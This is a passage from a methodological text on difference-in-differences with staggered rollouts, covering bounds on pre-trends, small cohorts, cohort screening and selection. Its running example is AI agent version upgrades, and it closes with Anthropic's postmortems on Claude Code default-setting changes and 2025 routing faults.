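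More precise data make the averaged approach worse, because the confidence sets shrink around the wrong value. When the latest cohort drifted in the opposite direction, the centre of these sets was off by more than 4 units, while the correct identified set was only 5 units wide. When trends were parallel, averaging did no harm and shortened the confidence sets by 1% to 12%.

Relative-magnitude bounds failed in the way the invented example suggests. In one simulation, the cohorts' fluctuations partly offset each other. With baseline noise and M̄ = 1 for both approaches, the averaged approach's intervals covered the true effect only 20.1% of the time, while the cohort approach's intervals covered it at least 99.7% of the time. The cohort approach is conservative because it has to allow for every combination of earlier changes that might have been the largest in each cohort.

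These failures are consistent with Rambachan and Roth's theory, because the simulated averages broke the bound that Liu placed on them, even though every cohort obeyed its own. To allow every drift that the cohort-level smoothness bound allows, the bound on the averages would have to be 8 to 14 times as large. For the overall average effect alone, 1.4 to 2.9 times would have been enough in the two settings with drift. An analyst can calculate that multiple only from the separate cohorts' earlier trends. An analyst with a reason to restrict the averaged path can validly do so, but Liu considers such a restriction hard to interpret.

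One common remedy keeps only the months for which every cohort has data. Hoshino and Nakano likewise keep the cohorts and weights fixed when comparing effects at different times since adoption. Liu tested such a balanced window in a ten-period version of the simulation. At baseline noise, coverage rose from 90.5% to 95.3% when the cohorts drifted in the same direction, and from 59.5% to 84.2% when they drifted in opposite directions. With a tenth of the noise, coverage rose from 7.6% to 68.7% in the first setting and stayed at zero in the second. The remaining errors arose because the comparison group still changed within the window.

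A balanced window also changes what is estimated, because it drops the later effects on early cohorts. It does not prevent the cohorts' pre-trends from cancelling under a relative-magnitude bound. In the invented example, the four months before and two months after the upgrade already form a balanced window with a fixed comparison group, and the averaged pre-trend is still exactly flat.

In the actual minimum-wage data, averaging across cohorts made the evidence look weaker under one type of bound and stronger under the other. The conventional imputation estimate was a fall in teenage employment of about 4.4%. With a smoothness bound, the cohort-level set excluded zero at M = 0 and M = 0.005 log points, and first included it at 0.01. The hybrid set based on averages included zero even at M = 0. It extended the 2007 counties' downward trend forward, although the later estimates came from counties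 whose earlier trends had been upward. With relative-magnitude bounds, the cohort-level set excluded zero only up to M̄ = 0.4, while the averaged imputation set excluded it up to 0.6 because averaging had smoothed out some earlier fluctuations.

### Few units in each cohort

Analysing cohorts separately requires estimating more quantities from the data. The two-cohort example has 14 coefficients apart from the baselines, so the analyst has to estimate 105 variances and covariances, which describe how large the sampling errors are and how they move together. With the averages, there are nine coefficients and only 45 variances and covariances to estimate.

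Liu tested this drawback by dividing 30 treated units into smaller and smaller cohorts, with another 30 units never treated. Trends were parallel throughout. The correction in the table adjusts the estimated covariances because estimates of variability from small groups tend to be too low.

| Units per cohort | Hybrid test | Hybrid test, corrected | Fixed-length interval | Fixed-length interval, corrected |
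|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| 6 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 94.4 | 96.1 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| 2 | 90.6 | 93.9 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

*Coverage of 95% confidence sets in Liu's cohort-level analysis with a smoothness bound, in per cent.*

The fixed-length intervals that Rambachan and Roth recommend for smoothness bounds fail badly in small cohorts. When the estimated covariances are noisy, some weights on earlier slopes appear precise by chance, and the software selects them because they shorten the interval. With two units per cohort, the intervals were 32% shorter than with the true covariances. Using the true covariances restored coverage to about 97%, but the correction barely helped.

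Fixed-length intervals also assume that slope changes before treatment stayed within M, whereas HonestDiD's default hybrid test limits only the changes that involve treated periods. In small cohorts, noise alone can make the earlier changes appear to exceed M. Liu found an extreme case in data on US community health centres, where two of the nine cohorts contained only two and six counties. The conventional estimates were falls of 12.4 and 7.2 deaths per 100,000. With M = 0.33, the cohort-level fixed-length interval lay entirely above zero and was centred on a rise of 28.8 deaths. With M = 0.83, its centre dropped to 2.7. The two smallest cohorts caused most of this change. The hybrid sets were stable but included zero for every M, partly because they projected earlier slopes over 15 years.

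A cohort with only one independent unit causes a more basic problem. Liu estimates sampling error from how much units differ from their cohort's average, and a lone unit never differs from its own average. The formula therefore assigns no sampling error to that cohort, even though the analyst knows least about it. In the minimum-wage data, all the counties treated in 2004 were in one state. Counties in a state share economic shocks, so the analyst has only one independent observation of that cohort, and the data cannot measure its state-wide shocks. When Liu dropped the cohort, every hybrid set included zero, whether the analysis treated counties or whole states as independent, so the evidence for an effect had depended on that cohort.

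### Keeping only the credible cohorts

A supplier could instead leave out the cohorts whose earlier trends look suspicious. Arora and Chand (2026), in *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences*, propose keeping only cohorts with nearly flat pre-trends, meaning that all their pre-treatment coefficients are within a threshold *c* of zero. The estimate is then the weighted average effect on the remaining cohorts, and violations in the dropped cohorts no longer bias it.

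Dropping cohorts makes the estimate noisier, so it helps only if the dropped cohorts were badly biased. Arora and Chand calculate how large the bias must be for two equally large cohorts with independent, equally precise estimates, where the first cohort is known in advance to be unbiased. An interval for both cohorts has to allow for bias in the second, so using the first alone gives a shorter interval once that bias exceeds 1.59 standard errors of a single cohort's estimate.

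If the analyst chooses cohorts using the same data that produce the estimate, a biased cohort can pass because sampling error happened to flatten its earlier coefficients. Arora and Chand correct for this by comparing the estimate only with values that would have let the same cohorts pass, much as Hoshino and Nakano correct for the choice of control group. Arora and Chand also let the analyst add random noise to the earlier coefficients before screening the cohorts, which makes the selection less dependent on the errors in the estimate.

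In simulations with many cohorts near the threshold, ordinary 95% intervals covered the true effect 90.6% of the time, and the corrected ones covered it 95.4% of the time. The corrected intervals are occasionally so long that their average length is infinite. Their median length was 0.545, compared with 0.444 when Arora and Chand chose cohorts using one part of the data and estimated the effect using another. As with control groups, choosing the cohorts before looking at the data makes the correction unnecessary.

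The correction cannot help with a cohort whose trend was flat before treatment and would have diverged afterwards. In one set of simulations, six of the 12 cohorts were biased. When the bias did not show in the earlier data, an average of 5.1 of the six passed, and dropping cohorts did not help. Arora and Chand therefore widen the interval by a further amount M, their limit on how far the remaining cohorts could have diverged in any later period. The analyst has to choose M, which is in the units of the outcome and is not the smoothness bound.

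Their application concerns the effect of the US shale boom on house prices from 1998 to 2019. They grouped counties by the year in which oil and gas production first rose sharply, and compared them with counties that had negligible production. Across all nine cohorts, the boom appeared to raise prices by 6.7 log points, or about 7%. With M̄ = 1, the relative-magnitude set ran from 1.0 to 13.3 log points, and the breakdown value was 1.2. The result looked robust because the largest averaged pre-boom coefficient was under 1 log point. But some cohorts had pre-boom coefficients as large as 11 log points. Their booms had begun during the housing run-up of the mid-2000s, and their trends largely disappeared in the average.

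Only the 2003, 2004 and 2005 cohorts passed a threshold of about 3 log points. Their estimated effect was −0.2. After correcting for the selection and setting M equal to the threshold, Arora and Chand obtained an interval from −7.3 to 6.3. This barely excludes the pooled estimate of 6.7, so it is weak evidence that the boom had no effect even in these counties. The choice of M is also only a benchmark. Four of the nine cohorts lay within about one standard error of the threshold, so a slightly different sample could have changed which cohorts passed.

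The main objection to the method is that it estimates the effect only for the cohorts it keeps. The three early cohorts may have responded differently from the later ones, and the data cannot separate a difference in effects from a difference in trends. Arora and Chand calculate that the early cohorts' estimate is the better guide to the effect on all the boom counties unless real differences in effects account for more than 3.3 of the 6.9-point gap between the two estimates. They also recommend describing the remaining cohorts by what they have in common, in this case a boom that did not coincide with the housing run-up.

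Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the supplier's decision. A credible estimate for two of five cohorts may be enough if the supplier wants to know whether the new version works at all, but it is of little use for deciding whether to upgrade healthcare customers if the screen dropped the healthcare cohort. The screen does not help in the invented rollout, because both cohorts have earlier coefficients of up to 1 point in size and any threshold would keep both or neither.

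### Waves with a few large customers

Suppose a supplier upgrades customers in waves of three. Each customer handles 30,000 support requests a month, so the sampling error in its monthly resolution rate is only about 0.3 points. But a new refund policy or a fault in a customer's own software can affect thousands of its requests at once. If such events move each customer's resolution rate independently by about 2 points a month, the standard error of a wave's month-to-month change is 1.6 points, even if the holdout's trend is known exactly. The largest of three estimated changes before the upgrade would then exceed 2 points about half the time even if trends were parallel, and recording more requests would barely reduce that frequency.

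The supplier should treat customers, rather than requests or individual users, as the independent units. Averaging four waves would halve the standard error to 0.8 points, but this is safe only if the waves would have drifted alike without the rollout and each is small relative to the group of customers still waiting. Liu advises analysts to plot each cohort's earlier trend to check whether the cohorts differ. With three customers per wave, the plots may be too noisy to show a difference.

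For waves this small, Liu's results favour the hybrid test with corrected covariances over fixed-length intervals. A wave with a single customer needs different treatment, and the supplier can either leave it out of the formal analysis and report its result separately or combine it with another wave. If the supplier records data monthly, waves released a week apart already belong to the same cohort, although their customers will have used the new version for different lengths of time in the first month. Giving waves released months apart the same start date would record some customers as upgraded before or after they actually were.

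A wave dominated by one customer can cause almost the same problem as a wave with only one customer. If the analyst weights customers by requests and one customer makes 83% of a wave's requests, Liu's correction multiplies that customer's contribution to the estimated error by about 2.4. The multiplier grows without limit as the customer's share approaches 100%. Weighting customers equally avoids this but changes which average effect the supplier estimates.

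Many small waves also make relative-magnitude bounds hard to compute. Any of a cohort's earlier changes might have been its largest, and that change could have been upward or downward, so the analyst has to run a separate test for every combination across cohorts. Two cohorts, one with three earlier changes and one with five, give 6 × 10 = 60 combinations. Nine cohorts with ten changes each give 20⁹, or about 500 billion. Liu left these bounds out of the health-centre analysis for this reason.

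Liu's method also requires a complete record for every customer in every period, and a group that never upgrades. If one of a wave's three customers cancels, the wave's later average and earlier trend describe different sets of customers. Dropping that customer from the earlier months too would make the record complete, but it would leave only two customers and exclude one that may have cancelled because of the new version.

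A supplier also should not apply Arora and Chand's screen to individual customers. They warn that a single unit's pre-trend is too noisy to select on, and that selecting on it would bring back pre-testing bias in its most severe form. Splitting the sample is hardly an option with three customers. The supplier can still decide which waves to trust before looking at their scores, using what it knows about why each customer upgraded when it did.

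## How customers come to be in a cohort

A supplier that knows why customers upgraded when they did must also know how scores on the old version vary over time before it can use that reason to set a value for M̄. If it upgrades its lowest-scoring customers first, for example, the bias depends on how long their low scores would have lasted.

### What each kind of selection requires

Take the earlier model of scores on the old version, with a fixed level for each customer and a monthly effect common to everyone, and call the remainder, ε, a shock:

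Yᵢₜ(0) = αᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

Ghanem and colleagues work out what parallel trends then requires of the shocks. Their answer depends on the information that decided who was treated, which they call ω. It could include a customer's fixed level, its past shocks or its expected gain from the new version. For an upgrade in month 5, parallel trends holds under every selection rule that uses ω, with or without an element of pure chance, if and only if:

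E[ε₅ − ε₄ | ω] = 0

In other words, nobody could have used that information to predict whose score was about to rise or fall relative to the average. In a staggered rollout, the condition has to hold for every pair of consecutive months.

| What decides who upgrades | What parallel trends requires |
|---|---|
| Anything, including future shocks | Each customer's shock is the same in both months |
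| Fixed traits | Customers with the same traits have the same average shock in both months |
| Past scores and other earlier information | A customer's expected shock next month equals its shock this month |
| Gains and costs that customers already know | Customers with the same gains and costs have the same average shock in both months |

*Conditions from Ghanem and colleagues, for the model above.*

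As the first row shows, a supplier cannot rely on parallel trends without assuming something about how customers are selected into cohorts. Without such an assumption, parallel trends would require every customer's score on the old version to change by the same amount, and the holdout's records would almost always show that the changes differ.

The condition in the third row is also demanding. It holds if shocks follow a random walk, in which a bad month never wears off. If bad months wear off, customers chosen for their low scores will improve whichever version they use. The condition in the fourth row is plausible if a customer's gain depends on something stable, such as the languages its own customers speak, but not if the gain depends on next month's shock. If customers can only estimate their gains from what they know beforehand, the third row applies instead.

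One objection is that parallel trends need not hold for every rule based on the same information, because the supplier used only one. Ghanem and colleagues reply that researchers seldom know the exact rule, and that parallel trends can hold under one rule alone by coincidence. In one of their simulations, parallel trends held only for particular combinations of how much people discounted the future and how strongly shocks were correlated over time.

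But a supplier may know exactly how it chose which customers to upgrade, because it wrote the rule. If it upgraded every customer that scored below 55 in month 4, Ghanem and colleagues would recommend replacing difference-in-differences with a method that uses this rule directly.

### Customers who choose for themselves

Marx, Tamer and Tang (2022), in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, study people and firms that look ahead, learn from experience and decide when to take up a treatment. Their simplest case shows that selection on past outcomes can badly bias an estimate. Suppose each customer has a 50% chance of meeting a monthly target on either version, regardless of the previous month's result. The supplier upgrades everyone who missed the target in month 4. In month 5, half of the upgraded customers meet it, up from none, and half of the others meet it, down from all. Difference-in-differences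 gives an effect of 100 percentage points, although the new version has no effect. Marx and colleagues show that under this rule, parallel trends holds only if no customer's outcome would have changed between the two months on the old version.

Customers can cause the same problem without any rule from the supplier. If a customer takes a bad month as evidence that the old version no longer suits it and upgrades for that reason, it has selected itself into a cohort based on a past outcome. Marx and colleagues find that, except in special cases, this kind of learning breaks parallel trends whenever it changes decisions.

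Parallel trends can still hold when customers try the new version and then keep or drop it according to how it performs, provided the trial tells them nothing about how they would do on the old version. Wanting to experiment does not in itself violate parallel trends either, because customers decide to experiment before they see the results. The same is true when an upgrade is irreversible, which gives customers a reason to wait. These findings assume that what customers know at the start does not predict how their scores would change on the old version.

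Marx and colleagues also describe an estimate that works regardless of which customers upgrade. If the average score across all customers would have stayed constant on the old version, the effect on the treated is the change in that average divided by the share of customers who upgraded. In the example with targets, half of all customers meet the target in both months, so the estimate is correctly zero.

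A constant average is implausible in the eight-month rollout because the holdout gained a point every month, but the supplier could bound the average trend instead. If it knows the trend across all customers to within 1 point, the effect is uncertain in either direction by 2 points if half of them upgraded, and by 20 points if only 5% did. This approach therefore suits large cohorts.

### Which rules earlier trends can reveal

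*When should pre-trends be parallel?* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the months before treatment. It assumes that scores follow the same model throughout, which is the most favourable case for a test of earlier trends.

When selection for the upgrade depends on fixed traits, trends are parallel before and after treatment under the same standard condition, so the earlier months are informative. When selection depends on past information, the pre-trends test can reject a valid study. Suppose shocks follow a random walk and the supplier upgrades customers with low scores in month 4. Their scores will therefore have fallen relative to the holdout's before the upgrade. On the old version, they would on average have stayed at that lower level, so measuring from month 4 gives the right answer despite the pre-trend.

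Selection on known gains can produce the opposite error. Suppose shocks are unrelated from month to month, and a customer's gain from upgrading depends on its shock in month 5. Customers who know their gains then select on that shock. Outcomes in earlier months are unrelated to it, so the pre-trend is flat, but trends diverge as soon as the upgrade arrives.

### A job-training programme with a known answer

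A flat pre-trend can also come from two movements that cancel out. Ghanem and colleagues show this with the National Supported Work programme, a US job-training scheme. The programme assigned places at random, so they can check difference-in-differences against an experimental estimate of the true effect. They combined 185 trainees from the experiment with a comparison group of 15,992 people from outside it, and measured the change in annual earnings from 1975 to 1978.

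Difference-in-differences estimated a gain of $3,621 (standard error 610), roughly double the experimental estimate of $1,794 (standard error 671). The usual check did not reveal the problem, since trainees' earnings rose by only $198 (standard error 280) relative to the comparison group's between 1974 and 1975.

A relative-magnitude bound based on that earlier change would have been too tight at M̄ = 1. It would have allowed the groups to drift apart by at most $198 a year, or $594 over three years, which is about a third of the $1,827 discrepancy. The identified set would have included the experimental estimate only if M̄ were at least about 3.1. A confidence set would be much wider than the identified set because the estimate of the earlier change is imprecise.

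To explain the discrepancy, Ghanem and colleagues split the bias into two parts. Suppose that a fraction *p* of each person's departure from average earnings carries over to the next period, and that a new shock is then added. The bias is:

(*p* − 1) × (treated average before − comparison average before) + (average new shock among treated − average new shock among comparison)

The first part is zero if departures from the average never fade (*p* = 1) or if the groups start at the same level. The second is zero if new shocks are unrelated to who received the treatment. When gaps can fade, a larger starting gap allows a larger bias.

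In 1975 the trainees earned $12,119 less than the comparison group. Ghanem and colleagues estimated *p* over three years as 0.60 from the trend before the programme and 0.70 from the comparison group. If new shocks were unrelated to treatment, the formula gives a bias of about $4,800 with the first estimate and $3,700 with the second. If the shocks instead differed between the groups as much as they had in 1975, when they lowered trainees' relative earnings by $2,049, the bias is about $2,800 or $1,600. The actual discrepancy lies between $1,600 and $2,800.

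The formula also explains the flat earlier trend. Trainees' earlier shortfall was shrinking, but new shocks in 1975 lowered their earnings by almost as much. These two effects would not necessarily keep cancelling out for three more years.

Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics halved the 1975 gap to $6,113 and reduced the discrepancy to $642. The same adjustment made a larger difference in the Medicaid data. Before treatment, states that expanded the programme had 53.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 adults than those that did not. If 5% of that gap had closed in a year, the bias would have been 2.7 deaths, as large as the estimated effect of −2.6. After adjustment the gap was 3.5, so the same 5% change would produce a bias of only 0.2.

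The remaining possibility is selection on new shocks. Ghanem and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for states, which could hardly have foreseen shocks to mortality such as disease outbreaks. A supplier's account managers may know much more about what their customers will do next month than states knew about those shocks.

### Deriving M̄ from the month that decided selection

Fenaroli uses a simple model of a training programme to justify a relative-magnitude bound. Scores follow the model above, and a fraction ρ of each shock, between 0 and 1, carries over to the next period:

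εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

The new part, η, is independent over time and normally distributed with constant variance. The model is stationary, so the spread of shocks does not change over time. Fixed levels are independent of shocks. The policymaker selects people whose earnings were low one period before the base period. In the invented rollout, the base is month 4, so this means selecting on month 3.

Let *d* be the average difference in shocks between treated and comparison customers in month 3. The difference shrinks to ρ*d* in month 4 and ρ²*d* in month 5, so it changes by −(1 − ρ)*d* before the release and −ρ(1 − ρ)*d* after it. The second change is ρ times the first, so M̄ = 1 is more than enough.

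Fenaroli considers only this timing. The other two rows of the table below come from a new calculation that extends the model, using the fact that a stationary, normally distributed process behaves the same way forwards and backwards in time. If the groups' shocks differ by *d* in the month that decided selection, they differ by ρᵏ*d* both *k* months later and *k* months earlier.

| Month that decided selection | Gap in month 3 | Gap in month 4 | Gap in month 5 | Change before release | Change after release | Required M̄ |
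|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *d* | ρ*d* | ρ²*d* | −(1 − ρ)*d* | −ρ(1 − ρ)*d* | ρ |
| 4 | ρ*d* | *d* | ρ*d* | (1 − ρ)*d* | −(1 − ρ)*d* | 1 |
| 5 | ρ²*d* | ρ*d* | *d* | ρ(1 − ρ)*d* | (1 − ρ)*d* | 1/ρ |

*The gap is the average shock among treated customers minus that among comparison customers.*

Suppose ρ = 0.2 and the new version has no effect. If the supplier chose customers whose month-4 shocks were 10 points below the holdout's, the gap goes from −2 to −10 and back to −2. The estimate is 8 points, all of which is recovery. The earlier change was also 8 points, so the set with M̄ = 1 runs from 0 to 16 and just includes the true effect of 0.

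If the supplier instead chose customers whose month-5 shocks would be 10 points above the holdout's, the gap would go from 0.4 to 2 to 10. The estimate would again be 8 points, but the earlier change would be only 1.6. With M̄ = 1, the set would run from 6.4 to 9.6, so the supplier would wrongly conclude that the new version works. The set would include zero only if M̄ were at least 5.

The last row of the table applies even if account managers can't foresee the month-5 shock perfectly, as long as their forecast (a tip about a customer's plans, for example) equals that shock plus an error unrelated to any customer's earlier shocks. If the forecast only extrapolates from month 4, they are selecting on month 4, and the required M̄ is 1.

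Most forecasts would combine the two. Suppose managers know the month-4 shock and can also foresee a share *q* of the variance of the new part of the month-5 shock. With the variance of shocks set to 1, the covariance of their best forecast with the shock is ρ² in month 3, ρ in month 4 and ρ² + *q*(1 − ρ²) in month 5. The gaps are proportional to these covariances, so the change after the release divided by the change before it is:

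*q*(1 + ρ)/ρ − 1

With ρ = 0.2, this equals 6*q* − 1. It is −1 when managers foresee nothing new, 2 when they foresee half of the variance, and 5 when they foresee all of it. M̄ must be at least the absolute value of this quantity. A supplier can therefore narrow the range of plausible values by asking its account managers what they knew when they chose customers.

In the last case, the required M̄ is only 1.25 if shocks are more persistent, with ρ = 0.8. If managers look further ahead and select on shocks in the second month after the release, the required M̄ rises to 1/ρ², or 25 when ρ = 0.2. If shocks are unrelated from month to month, selection on a future shock leaves no earlier trend, so no finite M̄ is large enough.

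These values also depend on the other assumptions. Fenaroli's ratio depends only on the forward equation, but the other two also require the process to look the same backwards in time. That requirement would fail for a new product whose customers are still settling in. If the variance of shocks fell by a third between months 3 and 4 and ρ = 0.5, selection on month 4 would require an M̄ of 2 rather than 1. ρ is also hard to estimate, because short histories tend to make shocks look less persistent than they are.

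The model also separates luck from lasting differences. The formula for the training programme does this only if past scores alone decided selection. Cohort 1 was 9 points behind the holdout in month 4. Suppose the supplier chose it for its low month-4 score, and shocks account for a fifth of the variance in scores between customers. Then about 1.8 points of the gap were bad luck. With ρ = 0.2, 80% of that would disappear in month 5, adding 1.4 points to the estimate. If the supplier had chosen cohort 1's customers for a fixed trait, such as being small businesses, the same gap would add nothing.

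Earlier trends can help distinguish these explanations. If the supplier had chosen cohort 1 because of a chance dip in month 4, the cohort's score should have fallen by 1.4 points relative to the holdout between months 3 and 4. The gap did not change, which counts against that explanation.

### Dissatisfied customers first

A supplier might upgrade the customers who complain most or have the lowest recent scores. If those customers were having a bad month, their recovery makes the new version look better than it is. The fall in their scores should appear in the pre-trend, so the earlier months help set the bound. In the stationary model, M̄ = 1 is enough if the supplier used scores from the base month or earlier. If it used scores from two months before the base month and ρ = 0.5, M̄ = 0.25 is enough.

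A smoothness bound with a small M would be a mistake here, because it extends the earlier fall into the following month, when the scores would have recovered. In the example with selection on month 4, the gap fell by 8 points before the release and rose by 8 after it. Extending the fall would raise the estimate from 8 to 16 and double the bias.

If the supplier knows that scores would have recovered without the new version, it can also treat the estimate as an upper limit on the effect. But a fall in scores does not by itself show that they would have recovered. Customers may have complained because the old version was becoming steadily less suited to their work, in which case their scores would have kept falling and the estimate is too low. The supplier needs to know what the complaints were about before it assumes which direction the bias runs.

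### Enthusiasts who opt in

Some customers opt in early because their staff enjoy trying new tools. This fixed trait causes no bias if their scores would have changed as much as other customers' had they all stayed on the old version. But early adopters may also have been learning the old version faster than others. The estimate would then be too high, and the difference in learning should show up as a steady pre-trend, so a smoothness bound is a natural choice.

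Other customers opt in because they have a particular use for the new version. Suppose a customer is about to start sending the agent harder requests, which the new version handles better. The customer's score would have fallen on the old version, so difference-in-differences understates the benefit. If customers opt in when easy requests are about to arrive, it overstates the benefit. Earlier trends are little help in detecting either bias, because the customer is responding to something that has not happened yet. Asking customers on the opt-in form why they want the new version would help the supplier tell these groups apart.

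### Customers who are about to expand

Account managers may offer the new version to customers who are about to expand their use of the product. This biases the estimated effect on usage upward, because usage would have grown anyway. It may also bias the estimated effect on the share of requests resolved downward, since an expansion can bring in unfamiliar requests.

The pre-trend is a poor basis for the bound whether the expansion's effect is temporary or lasting. If the expansion causes a temporary shock, the required M̄ can be as high as 1/ρ. A lasting expansion does not fit the stationary model, because the customer moves to a new level with no sign of it in earlier months. The supplier would do better to use the customer's signed contract or hiring plans to estimate how much the expansion would have changed the outcome, and base the bound on that estimate.

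### Later waves that depend on early results

A supplier may postpone later waves if early results are poor. In a guide to phased rollouts, drclab warns that adjusting the schedule in response to early outcomes breaks parallel trends across cohorts. It advises fixing the schedule in advance, or changing it only for operational reasons unrelated to outcomes.

The bias can arise even if the supplier never looks at the later waves' scores separately. Suppose it compares cohort 1 with the customers still waiting, and upgrades the next wave on time only if the new version looks good. The new version looks better when the waiting customers have a bad month. Waves upgraded on schedule will therefore tend to have just had a bad month, and their recovery will look like an effect of the upgrade. This is selection on past scores, so the bias is upward and the earlier months help set the bound. In a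 large wave, individual customers' luck averages out, and only shocks that many of them share, such as a regional outage, can cause much bias.

Earlier trends are less useful if the supplier postpones a wave until something else changes. Suppose the new version does badly at the first retailers, so the supplier makes the remaining retailers wait until they have rewritten their help pages. The rewrite then coincides with the upgrade, so the bias is again upward, but the earlier months do not show its size.

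### Cohorts chosen for more than one reason

A cohort may contain customers chosen in several of these ways. Suppose the supplier upgrades two equally large groups in month 5. The first group's shocks were 5 points below the holdout's in month 4, and the second group's will be 10 points above the holdout's in month 5. If ρ = 0.5, the first group's gap from the holdout was −2.5 points in month 3 and −5 in month 4, while the second group's was 2.5 and then 5. The cohort's average gap was therefore zero in both months, and the two groups' gaps also cancel in every earlier month.

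In month 5, the first group's gap would be −2.5 and the second's 10, so the cohort's average would rise to 3.75 points even if the new version did nothing. Because the average pre-trend is flat, a relative-magnitude bound would count all 3.75 points as an effect, whatever M̄ is. Analysing each cohort separately does not help, because the groups' pre-trends cancel out within the cohort. The supplier would need a record of why it chose each customer to analyse the two groups separately and give each its own bound.

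## When cohorts are exposed to different things

Even if the supplier knows exactly why each customer upgraded when it did, the release may bring cohort 1 more than a new version. Its customers may get training, new prompts or a different safety filter in the same month, and the release may change conditions for the holdout too. The event-study coefficient then has more parts:

βₜ = τₜ + δₜ + cₜ − sₜ − φ

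As before, τ is the version's effect on the treated and δ is the differential trend. The term c is how much other changes that arrive with the version move cohort 1's score relative to the holdout's. The spillover s is the release's effect on the holdout, and it has a minus sign because the analyst subtracts the holdout's change. The last term, φ, is how much expecting the upgrade changed cohort 1's score in month 4. If it lowered the score, the later gain looks too large.

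Cohort 1's coefficient of 5 in month 5 could therefore come from a version that adds only 1 point. Suppose onboarding adds 2 points, the holdout loses 1 point because its servers slow down, and cohort 1 lost 1 point in month 4 because it neglected its help pages while waiting. With no differential trend, the coefficient is 1 + 0 + 2 − (−1) − (−1) = 5.

### What earlier months can say about the bound

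An analyst can include the last three terms in δ and bound the total. Rambachan and Roth's method remains valid if the total satisfies the bound. But data from earlier months can justify M̄ only for kinds of disturbance that also occurred in those months.

| Disturbance | Evidence from before the release |
|---|---|
| Outages and server faults | Their usual size, if the records include some |
| Seasonal changes in requests | Their size at the same time of year, if the records cover it |
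| Routine edits to prompts and tools | The size of past edits' effects |
| Onboarding for upgraded customers | None |
| A grader that favours the new version's style | None |
| Spillovers from the release | None for the first cohort, some for later ones |
| Anticipation | Mixed with the differential trend after the announcement |

Suppose 3 of cohort 1's 5 points came from a new onboarding programme that began in month 5. The version's own effect is then 2, but the set with M̄ = 1 is [4, 6]. The set would include 2 only if M̄ were at least 3. A longer history would not help, because the programme did not exist in earlier months. The supplier would still be right that the version helps, since the breakdown value is 5, but would overstate the benefit by at least a factor of two.

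Earlier releases are the closest available record of such effects. If the supplier also ran onboarding with the previous version, that release shows how far scores can jump when a new version and onboarding arrive together, but not how much of the jump came from onboarding.

### When onboarding is part of the treatment

Whether onboarding is a confounder depends on what the supplier is trying to decide. If every future customer will get the same onboarding with the upgrade, the supplier wants the combined effect of the two, which is 5 points. If engineers trained cohort 1 in person and cannot do the same for thousands of other customers, the 5 points do not predict what later customers will gain. Onboarding is also a confounder if the supplier wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one. If cohort 1 would have received the training in month 5 even without an upgrade, the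 training's effect is part of the differential trend.

The combined effect may differ from the sum of the two effects, because training can be more useful with the new version. The figures below are cohort 1's possible scores in month 5.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Without onboarding | 55 | 57 |
| With onboarding | 56 | 60 |

*Invented data.*

The new version adds 2 points without onboarding and 4 with it. Onboarding adds 1 point on the old version and 3 on the new one. So onboarding accounts for 3 of the 5 points only if the comparison starts from customers who already have the new version. The supplier observes 60 and, under parallel trends, can infer 55. To fill in the other two cells, it needs customers who received only one of the two changes.

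Changes in default settings raise the same issue. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, notes that its coding agent Claude Code uses a higher default level of reasoning effort with Claude Opus 4.7 than with other models. A user who upgrades to Opus 4.7 and keeps the defaults therefore changes both the model and the effort level. This combined change is the right treatment to evaluate when deciding whether to upgrade, but not when comparing the models at equal effort.

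Safeguards and tools may also count as part of the effect or not. Suppose a precautionary filter makes the new version pass 4 in every 100 requests to a human, and the version would otherwise have resolved half of them. The filter lowers the resolution rate by 2 percentage points. That reduction is part of the effect if customers can't have the version without the filter, but not if the supplier will remove the filter after the launch. If the new version can issue refunds only because the supplier connected a refund tool for cohort 1, the same test applies to the tool.

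### Several systems under one version name

The assumption that rules out spillovers usually has a second part, as Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, explain: the treatment must have no hidden versions. AI products often break it, because the supplier changes the software around a model without changing the model's name. (Releases of successively named versions are a separate problem.)

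The April 2026 post describes three such changes. A Claude Code user who stayed on Opus 4.6 with the default settings would have used five different configurations in seven weeks:

| Dates in 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | – |
| 4–25 March | Medium | – |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Bug that discarded earlier reasoning |
| 7–9 April | High | Same bug |
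| 10–15 April | High | – |
| 16–19 April | High | Prompt that limited the length of replies |
| From 20 April | High | – |

Anthropic had announced the new default effort level inside the product, but most users kept it. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and the company took over a week to find it. None of the three changes affected customers who used the models through the programming interface (API). Anthropic says the changes together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each affected different traffic on a different schedule.

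Such changes bias the estimate only if they affect the two groups differently. The length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, and in one later evaluation it lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. In a before-and-after comparison, that loss would have looked like an effect of the new model. Comparing Claude Code users who upgraded with those who stayed on Opus 4.6 would have largely removed it, since both groups had the prompt, but comparing them with API customers would not have. Even within Claude Code, the effect of the idle-session bug would not have cancelled out if one group returned to idle sessions more often than the other.

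### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

An earlier set of faults shows how uneven exposure can be. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces a decline in Claude's response quality to three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when the company's routing system started misrouting about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming feature that let the model take in up to a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

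Exposure depended heavily on how customers reached the model. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. If most of a supplier's early cohort bought access directly and most of its holdout used Bedrock, the fault would have appeared almost entirely as a difference between the groups. Routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some conversations were therefore affected repeatedly, and a small cohort could have been affected much more than the overall percentage suggests.

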